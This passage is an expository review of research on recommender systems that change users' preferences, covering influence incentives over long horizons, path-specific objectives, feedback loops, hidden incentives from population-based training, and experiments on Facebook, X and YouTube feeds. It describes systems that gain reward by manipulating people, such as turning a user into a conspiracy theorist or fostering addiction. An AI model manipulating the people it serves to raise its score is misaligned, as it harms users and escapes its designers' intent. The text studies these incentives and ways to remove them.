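Under these conditions, every score-maximising policy changes the user if the horizon is long enough. The proof works because the change brings a one-time loss in score but a gain at every later step. The same reasoning applies to the five-step example, although it has an intermediate set of preferences that the theorem doesn't allow for. B scores 1.5 per step in the long run, compared with 1 for A. The weaker version of B scores only 1, so it fails the last condition.

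Carroll and colleagues illustrate the result with Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. The first showing scores −100 because Bob hates such content. He loves it by the next showing, so every later showing scores 100. If the system optimises over more than two steps, the highest-scoring policy is to convert him.

The paper calls the theorem's conditions weak, but not allowing users to return to earlier preferences is a substantial restriction. People often return to old interests, and a system whose users keep drifting back would have to change them again each time, which may not be worthwhile. The theorem also doesn't establish how long the horizon must be. If the gain per step is tiny, the horizon could be longer than anyone uses a platform.

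A longer horizon can also remove an incentive to change the user. Clickbait raises engagement today but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, so they engage less later. Carroll and colleagues treat this disillusionment as a change in the user that a system with a one-step horizon has an incentive to cause. A system with a longer horizon accounts for the later losses and avoids clickbait. According to the paper, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

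The incentive to influence the user can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one of the paper's constructed cases, leaving the user alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the user gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then a reward that starts at 9 and falls by one each step.

| Horizon | Leaving the user alone | Influencing the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
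| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influencing the user is worthwhile only at horizons between 6 and 15. A designer who found the incentive at a horizon of 10 could remove it by shortening the horizon to 5 or lengthening it to 16. However, a real platform has many ways of influencing people, each worthwhile over its own range of horizons. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a company that lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, but in doing so creates an incentive to foster addiction.

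### Keeping the horizon short

Shortening the horizon is still the simplest way to remove incentives for strategies whose rewards come later. A system can't learn a ten-step strategy for changing someone if its training counts rewards from only three steps. The designer doesn't have to decide which changes are good, or measure preferences at all.

The drawback is that the system also ignores benefits that take time to appear, such as a user's growing trust in its recommendations. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a compromise in which several models jointly choose what to show. The models that represent other interests, such as those of content creators, would use reinforcement learning, but the one that represents the user would not. They haven't built or tested such a system.

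It can also be hard to tell whether a system's horizon is really short. Many recommenders, such as Pinterest's, choose one slate at a time but rank items by a long-term measure. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system can end up with the same policy as one trained by reinforcement learning. Its predictions depend on what users did after seeing an item, which depends on what the system showed them next. Each time engineers retrain the system on new data, its predictions reflect the effects of its latest policy.

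The five-step example shows how this can happen. Suppose the system ranks items by the total engagement it predicts for this visit and the next three. It starts by showing everyone A, except for a few times when it shows B at random to collect data. Each cell in the table gives the predicted total for A, then for B.

| Retraining | User has never seen B | User has seen B once | User has seen B twice or more |
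| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 / 1.8 | 2.4 / 1.2 | 0 / 1.5 |
| Second | 4 / 1.8 | 2.4 / 5.7 | 4.5 / 6 |
| Third | 4 / 4.2 | 4.8 / 5.7 | 4.5 / 6 |

After the first retraining, the system shows B only to people who already prefer it completely. This makes a half-changed user look more valuable, because one more showing of B now leads to a run of visits worth 1.5 each. After the second retraining, the system shows B to half-changed users too. After the third, it shows B to new users as well, and so overwrites everyone's preferences even though it has never planned more than one slate.

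The effect may be weaker in real systems. The argument assumes accurate predictions and users whose behaviour doesn't change for other reasons, and platforms also filter and rearrange their slates to add variety. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study how much these factors weaken the effect, but still suggest that the effective horizon of a regularly retrained system is probably that of the longest-term metric it optimises.

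A system with a one-step horizon has no incentive to change its users, but it can still do so by showing them more of what they click on.

### Path-specific objectives

Another approach keeps the long horizon but does not count what the system would gain by changing the user. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action. They count a person's preferences as delicate, since few designers would want to write down which preferences people ought to have.

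Their causal diagram divides the world into delicate and robust parts. In a recommender, the delicate part is the user's preferences, and the robust part might include how much bandwidth the videos use. Arrows run from the choice of slate to both parts, and from both parts to the reward. Each part can also affect the other at the next step. The system has an incentive to control preferences if a path of arrows leads from its choice, through preferences, to the reward.

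The method removes every arrow that leads from the system's choices to preferences, whether directly or through the robust part. It does this only in the calculation used for training, since nobody can remove the arrows in the real world. To score an action, the designer estimates the reward it would bring if preferences developed as they would have under some default action. The system therefore gains nothing by changing preferences.

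The designer has to choose that default course. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate what would happen under a policy the designer trusts. The designer could instead use a rule for how preferences normally develop, or hold them at their current value. If they are held at their current value, a new user in the five-step example is treated as having preferences (1, 0) throughout. B then scores 0 at every step and A scores 1, so the system shows A whatever its horizon.

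Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the robot can push them into a river to get past. An ordinary reward-maximising robot pushes the person in and gets 10. A robot with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route for a reward of 1. The method accepts this lower reward by design.

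If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the second robot takes the short way. When the researchers gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes barged by accident and then took advantage of the result, and its average reward rose to 1.43. A recommender that worked the same way wouldn't try to change anyone's preferences, but it would serve preferences that it had changed by accident.

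Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal and visited more often, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Training periodically replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may fairly win loyalty by providing good service.

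All three ways of choosing the default slowed the drift in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none stopped it. In this simulation, even random recommendations changed users' preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster because they kept showing each user the same topics.

The method therefore depends on what Farquhar and colleagues call stability, the assumption that actions not aimed at changing preferences are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. But they also describe a case where the assumption fails because the content that most interests a user would also radicalise them, and they know of no general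 way to prove that it holds.

It fails in the five-step example too. Suppose a friend introduces the user to B, which moves their preferences to (0.6, 0.8). The system now scores items as if preferences were fixed at that value, which gives B 1.2 and A 0.6. It therefore shows B, and the user's preferences move permanently to (0, 1). The path-specific objective gave the system no reason to cause this change or to avoid it.

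The method blocks welcome influence as well. The system gains nothing by helping a thriller reader to enjoy demanding novels.

The method is harder to put into practice than the small simulations suggest. Designers need a causal diagram of how a feed affects people, a way to observe preferences, and knowledge of how those preferences would have developed under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't settle the last of these for effects over more than one step, so designers have to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

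The designer must also decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. They treated loyalty as robust, so their corrected recommenders changed it about as fast as the uncorrected ones, as they intended. But if people come back out of compulsion and not because the service is good, the same objective leaves the system with a full incentive to strengthen the compulsion.

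## How short-sighted systems and product testing change users as well

A short-sighted recommender can change its users through a feedback loop. Suppose someone with a mild interest in cooking watches a cooking video and enjoys it. They now like cooking slightly more, so they are more likely to click on the next cooking video. With each click, the system raises its estimate of their interest and shows them more cooking. The system selects videos only to match the person's current interests, but after a few hundred sets of recommendations, cooking may have replaced most of what they used to watch.

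A similar loop can narrow a feed without changing anyone's tastes. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example of a film recommender that learns from ratings of films it recommended. It wrongly infers that two users have the same preferences, and its recommendations to them converge. Better inference would correct that error, but if users' tastes are changing, accurate estimates can speed up the change.

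### When interest runs away

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, worked out when such a loop pushes a person's interest to extremes. They represent the user's interest in an item as a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if they don't. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), or 50% at μ = 0 and 88% at μ = 2. Each time the system shows the item, the user's interest changes:

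μ rises by δ if the user clicks, and falls by δ if they don't

Expected change in μ = δ × (2 × chance of a click − 1)

With δ = 0.1, each showing raises μ by about 0.01 on average for a user at μ = 0.2, and by about 0.08 for a user at μ = 2. Users at −0.2 and −2 lose the same amounts on average. Near zero, the outcome depends heavily on chance. If the system keeps showing the item, a user who starts at 0.2 has roughly a three in four chance of liking it more and more, and a one in four chance of increasingly disliking it.

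Jiang and colleagues also prove two general results about an item that the system shows indefinitely. They call interest "weakly degenerate" if its distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if it later comes back. This happens if there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising, and below which it always has a chance of falling. Interest is "strongly degenerate" if it moves beyond every limit and stays there. For this, two further conditions are enough:

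- No single showing changes interest by more than some fixed amount.
- Once interest is high enough, it rises on average by at least some minimum per showing, and once it is low enough, it falls on average by at least that much.

Jiang and colleagues describe these conditions as very mild, and those for weak degeneracy are so mild that meeting them tells us little. Suppose δ is negative, so that clicking on an item makes the user a little tired of it. Interest then hovers around zero, but it still counts as weakly degenerate because, given unlimited time, random variation will carry it past any limit. Strong degeneracy is the worrying kind, and it requires interest to keep reinforcing itself however high it gets.

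A simpler version without randomness shows the same divide. If interest follows the rule μ_{t+1} = (1 + k)μ_t + b, then with k = 0.1 and b = 0 an interest of 1 grows to 2.6 after ten showings and 117 after fifty. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, it settles at 2. In general, interest settles if k is between −2 and 0, and moves ever further from its balance point if k is above 0 or below −2, unless it starts exactly there.

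The researchers then simulated a user and 100 items, with the system showing five items at each of 5,000 steps. They compared five recommenders:

| Recommender | What it shows | Speed of runaway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal oracle | The items with the highest δ, which maximises long-run clicks | Fastest |
| Oracle | The items the user likes most at present | Second |
| Thompson sampling | Items that look good from past clicks, with some exploration | Third |
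| Upper confidence bound | The same, but it tries every new item first | Fourth |
| Random | Any five items | Slowest |

The oracle, a perfectly accurate but short-sighted system, caused runaway interest without planning ahead. Planning made the runaway faster. Under every recommender except the random one, both the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items. The paper's claim that interest in every simulated item runs away can't be right in the strong sense, because the simulation drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01. About half the items therefore had a negative δ, which pulled interest back towards zero.

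Making the oracle less accurate did not reliably help. A little random noise sped up the runaway, because it helped the system find the items with the highest δ. Only larger amounts slowed it. The best remedy in the paper combines continual random exploration with a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, so that the system need not show any item indefinitely. Even then, neither oracle stopped the runaway. A real feed gets new posts every minute, but the paper's "items" can also be whole categories, and a new football clip does not add a new category.

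### Preference amplification and the Facebook experiment

In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021), Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues at Harvard and Facebook object that this model treats items as unrelated and has no systematic rule for what the system recommends. Their model uses matrix factorisation, a common technique that describes each user and item by a short list of features. The system keeps an estimate û of the user's preferences and gives each item x the score s = û·x. It predicts that the user will like the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It shows higher-scoring items more often, and a constant β sets how strongly it favours them. After each response, it adjusts û to reduce its prediction error.

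The crucial assumption concerns drift. The user likes a positively scored item slightly more than the system predicts, and a negatively scored item slightly less:

Actual chance = predicted chance + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity to influence, and α is the predicted chance of the less likely response, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a user with γ = 0.5, the formula gives these figures:

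| Score | Predicted chance of liking the item | Actual chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 38% | 21% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 79% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.6% |

The drift is largest for mild opinions and almost zero for firm ones. Because it never reaches zero, the system's scores keep underestimating how strongly the user likes or dislikes things. Each time the system corrects a score, the user drifts again.

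Kalimeris and colleagues prove that this process has exactly one fixed point, an estimate that the expected update leaves unchanged, provided that the items' features vary in every direction. It is û = 0, where the system predicts a 50% chance for everything and shows items at random. From any other starting point, however close to zero, every expected update increases the length of û. If the features are also uncorrelated and suitably scaled, every non-zero score keeps its sign and grows in size. The paper leaves open how fast any of this happens.

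The result depends a lot on the model's assumption that users have no tastes apart from the score the system gives each item. If the system mistakenly gives horror films a score of 0.5, the modelled user will then like 79% of them. A real person who hates horror would stop clicking, and the system would correct the score.

In simulations with invented items and with real film and song ratings, the predicted chance of liking an item moved towards 0 or 1. The feed narrowed faster when β was higher or the user was more sensitive. Some simulations also included problematic content, which made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. For users already inclined to like this content, the chance of seeing it kept rising however rare it was. Removing most of the problematic items did not stop the drift, because ordinary items with similar features still led users towards the rest.

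They therefore prefer to intervene for each user separately, by showing less of a type of content to people who already see a lot of it. In the simulations, they did this by making the system slower to update its estimate of the user, either over time or for features where the estimate was already large. The feed then stayed more varied.

Changing how a live system learns was not practical, so in the test on Facebook's video recommender the researchers lowered some videos' scores instead. They used a classifier to find videos with borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allow. If such videos made up more than 25% of what a user saw, averaged over a week, the system multiplied their scores by 0.1 in that user's later sessions. The test ran for three weeks, with about 37,000 users in each of the treatment and control groups. Both groups saw about the same amount of borderline content at first,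 but the treatment group saw progressively less, and the difference was statistically significant. The treatment group also interacted with content "up to 2%" more. Facebook's own summary of the research, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), gives the increase as simply 2%.

The experiment is good evidence that Facebook could cut exposure to these videos without losing engagement. It is much weaker evidence about preference amplification, because it measured what people saw and how often they interacted, not what they wanted. Cutting a video's score by nine tenths should reduce exposure to it in any case, so the fall doesn't show whether the recommender had given anyone a taste for such videos, or whether that taste faded during the three weeks.

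The researchers also reported the intervention's success in terms of engagement. If it had restored people's earlier tastes but led them to comment less, it would have looked like a failure by this standard. Kalimeris and colleagues interpret the extra interactions as a sign that echo chambers had been giving people a bad experience. The ranking may instead have overestimated how much people wanted these videos, in which case it had mismeasured their preferences without changing them.

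### Where the loop leads

Both models assume that liking something leads a person to like it more. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, assume instead that preferences move towards whatever the system shows:

New preferences = old preferences + h × (item − old preferences)

With a step size of h = 0.1, a user at (1, 0) who sees the item (0, 1) moves to (0.9, 0.1). The step size shrinks over time because research on how people form preferences suggests that early experiences matter most. The recommender treats the user's preferences as fixed and tries to learn them from responses.

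Under this rule, a user's preferences are always a blend of their starting preferences and the items they have seen, so they can't grow without limit. There is always at least one resting point, where the user's preferences equal the average of the items the system shows to someone with those preferences. In the model behind the Facebook experiment, the only resting point is a user with no leanings. This difference comes mainly from the models' different assumptions about how users drift.

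The outcome also depends on how strongly the recommender favours its highest-scoring items, which the paper represents by a constant a. If a is small enough, there is only one resting point, so users' initial preferences have no bearing on where they can settle. The paper proves this for a below 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the most that the table of item features can stretch a vector. If a is large, there can be several resting points, and a user's initial preferences help to decide which one they reach. In one simulation with three items, three users with different initial preferences ended up with the same preferences when a was 7, and with different ones when a was 8. (The proof guarantees a single resting point in this example only for a below 1, so it is very cautious.)

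This complicates the case for adding randomness to a feed. In the model from Jiang and colleagues, a random feed changes the user most slowly. Here, a completely random feed draws everyone towards the average of the catalogue and eventually erases their original preferences. A recommender that heavily favours its top items preserves some trace of those preferences, but pulls the user towards a narrow set of items. At every resting point, the system's estimate matches the user's current preferences exactly, so an engineer who checked only whether the system had learned what people want would find nothing wrong.

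So interest can run to extremes, settle down, or become the same for everyone, depending on the rule the modellers chose for how interest changes. None of these papers estimated that rule from how people actually change. People also get bored, and their friends, jobs and other apps influence them. The models show that a short-sighted recommender can change its users. To find out by how much, researchers need experiments that measure people's attitudes.

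### Hidden incentives and selection

Engineers usually try out many versions of a recommender and keep those that perform best. This selection can favour versions that change users, even if every version is short-sighted.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience so that clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would raise the score but the learning algorithm would not learn it. A short horizon hides incentives whose rewards come later, and they examine whether other changes to training could reveal these incentives again.

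They built two deliberately simple tests. In one, a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A short-sighted program should therefore defect every time and get −0.5 per round, although always cooperating would get it 0. Cooperating is like changing a user, because both give up some reward now for more later. A program that is supposed to be short-sighted fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

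In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next time. The program fails to the extent that it predicts less accurately now to make the next prediction easier.

Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each copy still learned with a one-step horizon and was scored the same way, but with large populations and short intervals, the programs often failed. A copy that keeps cooperating does better than one that keeps defecting, so selection can spread cooperation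 even though no copy is trained to look ahead.

They failed even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to have a higher reward. Q-learning can make the same mistake without any selection. When it was set to count only the current reward, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. This happened only when the researchers started it in a particular way, and otherwise it always learned to defect.

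They also simulated a news recommender much like the one Farquhar and colleagues used, in which recommendations increase users' interest in a topic and satisfied users come back more often. Population-based training, which selected the most accurate of 20 recommenders every ten steps, improved accuracy faster. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, those from population-based training had caused more change when accuracy was above about 60% and less when it was below. The extra change above 60% was therefore not just a side effect of higher accuracy.

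Within a few hundred steps, one type of user usually made up almost the whole audience. A recommender's average score can therefore rise because people who were hard to predict have left, even if nobody's preferences have changed. Anyone looking for preference change in a platform's records has to separate the effect of users leaving from changes in the people who stayed.

### Product tests as a selection process

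A team that keeps whichever version of a feed wins on engagement is also selecting by results, though Krueger and colleagues do not discuss product tests. Suppose a company tests two versions on users like the one in the five-step example. One always shows A and the other always shows B, so neither involves planning ahead. Based on the running totals given earlier, A wins a three-visit test and B wins a five-visit test. After a five-visit test, the company gives B to everyone, which changes their preferences.

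The length of the test therefore acts as a horizon, even though neither version has a long horizon itself. The result also depends on the measure. If the team compares only the latest visit instead of the total, B leads by 1.2 to 1 from the second visit onwards.

This argument is an extrapolation from simulations, and product tests probably exert less selection pressure than population-based training. A team compares a handful of versions, not hundreds, and may reject a winner for other reasons. In the simple tests, selection had its strongest effects when populations were large and replacement was frequent. But companies can repeat their tests for years, on users already influenced by earlier winners.

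A platform can thus remove the influence incentive from its ranking system and still change its users, through the feedback loop or through its choice of product versions. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between a system that has no incentive to change people's preferences and one that has an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the system with no incentive, because they don't want a system to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. But removing the incentive to change preferences doesn't prevent a system from changing them by accident.

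Context swapping, the proposed remedy for selection, trains several programs in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves them to a different copy at every step. If a program gives up reward now to improve its environment, the next program there gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that gave up the reward. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level without selection, although with small populations and very short intervals the programs still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also stopped Q-learning from learning to cooperate.

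In the news simulation, however, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable there because the copies of the audience become increasingly different, so the best recommendations for one may not suit another.

The five-step example suggests a further reason. Suppose the company divides its users into two groups and swaps the two versions of the feed between them after every visit:

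| Step | Group 1 sees | Score | Group 2 sees | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A | 1 | B | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 | A | 0.6 |
| 2 | A | 0.6 | B | 1.2 |
| 3 | B | 1.2 | A | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0 | B | 1.5 |

The version that shows B now wins by 3.9 to 2.2, a wider margin than before. In the prisoner's dilemma, earlier cooperation benefits whichever program comes next. But a user who has acquired a taste for B is worth more to a version that shows B and less to its rival.

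## What experiments on feeds and chatbots have found

To find out how feeds and chatbots change real people, researchers have to compare people who have used one system with similar people who have used another. Most large experiments of this kind concern politics, so they measure opinions and feelings about parties. Few measure tastes, meaning how much people value particular kinds of item.

### Ratings that follow the recommender's guess

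In an early laboratory study, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether a recommender's prediction influences how much people say they like something. They expected anchoring, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust too little.

In the first experiment, 206 people watched a television episode they hadn't seen before and rated it from 1 to 5. Before rating it, most of them saw a made-up rating of either 1.5 or 4.5, which the researchers presented as a recommender's prediction of the rating they would give. Some saw this prediction before the episode and others afterwards. The researchers told some participants that the system was still in early development. A second experiment used a real recommender and shifted its predictions up or down, and a third used jokes instead of television.

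People's ratings moved towards the number they saw. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), reports that the effect grew steadily with the size of the shift in the displayed number. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so the number alone did not explain it.

It is less clear that anyone's taste changed. A person who would have given the show a 3, but gives it 3.5 after seeing a prediction of 4.5, may have enjoyed it more or may have deferred to the system when rating it. Adomavicius and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people re-rated films they had already seen. Their ratings stayed consistent when they saw no prediction, but moved up or down when they saw one a point away from their old rating. They had watched the films long before, so the prediction can only have changed their memory or their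 answer.

Participants in the television experiment rated the episode straight after watching it, so the results don't show whether the effect lasted until the next day or made them more likely to watch another episode. The researchers chose the false predictions themselves, so the experiments also don't test the effects of optimising for engagement.

*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, a later paper by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, treats the effect mainly as a distortion of the data. A system that displays a prediction of 4.5 pulls the user's rating towards 4.5. It then learns from that rating, and its predictions look more accurate than they are. This is a problem for any platform that wants to replace clicks with users' own ratings, because what it displays can influence those too.

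### Switching a feed's algorithm off, and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, found that these users engaged less and saw different political content, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change over three months. A related experiment showed Facebook users less content from like-minded sources, and their attitudes didn't change either.

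This result could mean that ranking has no effect on political views, or that it had already changed them before the experiment began. In the five-step example, a user who has reached (0, 1) stays there if the system goes back to showing A, so an experiment that removed B would find no change.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one, and the reverse. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the two. The researchers paid active users in the United States to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before the study.

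| Outcome at the end | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Shared Republican policy priorities (average score) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
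| Held a negative view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Every difference between the first two columns is statistically significant, and none between the last two is. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on made opinion 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching it off moved opinion 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties, or their wellbeing.

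The people who switched to the algorithm ended up with opinions close to those of people who had used it all along, as we would expect if it had shifted the long-standing users' opinions earlier. But the two groups also differ in age, education and ethnicity, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists. Their posts then appeared in the chronological feed too, because it shows posts from followed accounts. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not switched. Only 599 participants provided this data at the end, so the figure is rough.

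This weakens the case for treating follows as a record of what users wanted before a feed influenced them.

The evidence that the effect persists is indirect, because nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. Gauthier and colleagues infer persistence by comparing two groups, one of which had made the effort to leave X's default setting. The asymmetry remained after they adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality could contribute to it. Many people who had chosen the chronological feed had presumably seen the algorithmic one before, so the experiment may have measured the effect of returning to the algorithm more than that of first encountering it.

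It's also unclear how much of the shift came from optimising for engagement. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, and people who switched to it engaged more. But the algorithm also favoured conservative posts, which were 20% more likely to appear in its feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3% more likely to. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on what a platform's owner wants. The experiment compared two complete feeds, so it can't separate the effect of pursuing engagement from that of other aims. It also doesn't show that X gained engagement from the change in people's opinions, which an influence incentive would require.

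### Re-ranking hostile political posts

A more targeted experiment changed one type of content and left the rest of the feed alone. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) studied 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party, by asking participants to rate their warmth towards the other side from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer".

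Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed. A language model looked for political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices or opposition to cooperation between the parties. These posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then for seven days moved these posts down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

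The first version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports detailed results, each given as the difference from the control group in points on a 100-point scale.

| Measure | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked after the experiment | +2.1 | −2.5 |
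| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on mood did not show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. The effect on warmth was still present the day after the experiment ended, but the researchers did not measure it after that. The margins of error are wide. For the group with fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval for warmth after the experiment runs from 0.2 to 4.1 points.

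Piccardi and colleagues note that affective polarisation in the United States has changed by about two points in three years. A two-point change would be hard to notice in any one person, though the comparison makes a week's effect sound very large. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, an outside expert said the experiment took place in the most heated phase of the election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics, so the effect might not be the same size in calmer times.

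This experiment also measured engagement. The treatment groups did not differ significantly from their control groups in how often they opened X, how long they stayed, or how often they posted, replied, reposted or liked. An engagement metric would therefore have scored the feeds about equally, although they left people with different feelings towards their fellow citizens. The change was in feelings rather than tastes, but it is still a real example of the problem Carroll and colleagues described, in which a metric fails to detect a change in people. The result is not conclusive, because people who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. Piccardi and colleagues accept that a larger study might find a real difference in reposting.

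The researchers decided which posts to move, rather than leaving the choice to an engagement-maximising system. They suspect that X's ranking already amplifies hostile posts, because political posts received more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts received no more engagement than moderate ones, so on these figures a ranking that maximised engagement would favour politics without particularly favouring hostility. The 2025 audit of Twitter's ranking, however, found that it amplified posts hostile to the other side, so the question remains open.

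The browser extension changed only the posts most likely to make people hostile, whereas switching between feeds changes the whole feed, including the amount of entertainment and news. This may explain why the result differs from that of the seven-week study, in which X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarisation.

### One-sided recommendations on YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested critics' long-standing claim that YouTube radicalises people by recommending ever more extreme videos. The four experiments involved 8,883 people on a site that imitated YouTube.

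In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next from four recommendations, and so on for up to five videos. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube but changed the mix, so that three of the four videos took the same side as the video just watched for one group, and two did for the other. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average. They answered questions about the issue a week before watching and again immediately afterwards, and the researchers used the answers to score each person from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

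The one-sided recommendations had almost no detectable effect on opinions. Both exceptions came from one of the two minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 to the right. The first three experiments were large enough to reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. The choice of first video affected moderates' opinions in some cases, so the method could detect persuasion.

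Viewing behaviour changed more. With one-sided recommendations, the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose rose by 6 percentage points, and the liberal share of those that conservatives chose fell by 12. According to Liu and colleagues, people who picked at random would have shifted by about 12 points, because more videos from one side were on offer. A company that looked only at viewing records might conclude that these people had become more partisan. Their survey answers suggest that most had kept their opinions and were choosing from a different selection of videos.

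The fourth experiment removed the choice and showed people a fixed sequence of minimum-wage videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequence had no additional effect on their opinions. The researchers also measured YouTube's actual recommendations on these topics and found that extreme videos led on average to slightly more moderate ones.

Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing. They point out that 23 minutes is much longer than usual in persuasion research, where exposure in comparable experiments was typically under two minutes, and some of those experiments found strong effects. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the experiments were too short to change anyone's mind, but a weaker one to the worry about feedback loops, in which small changes accumulate.

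Suppose that each evening on YouTube moves a person's opinion by 0.01 on a scale of length 1, too little for these experiments to detect. If none of the change fades, it adds up to 0.5 after fifty evenings. If half of the accumulated change fades before each new evening, the total never exceeds 0.02. The long-run effect therefore depends heavily on how quickly opinions drift back, and a survey taken straight after the videos cannot measure that.

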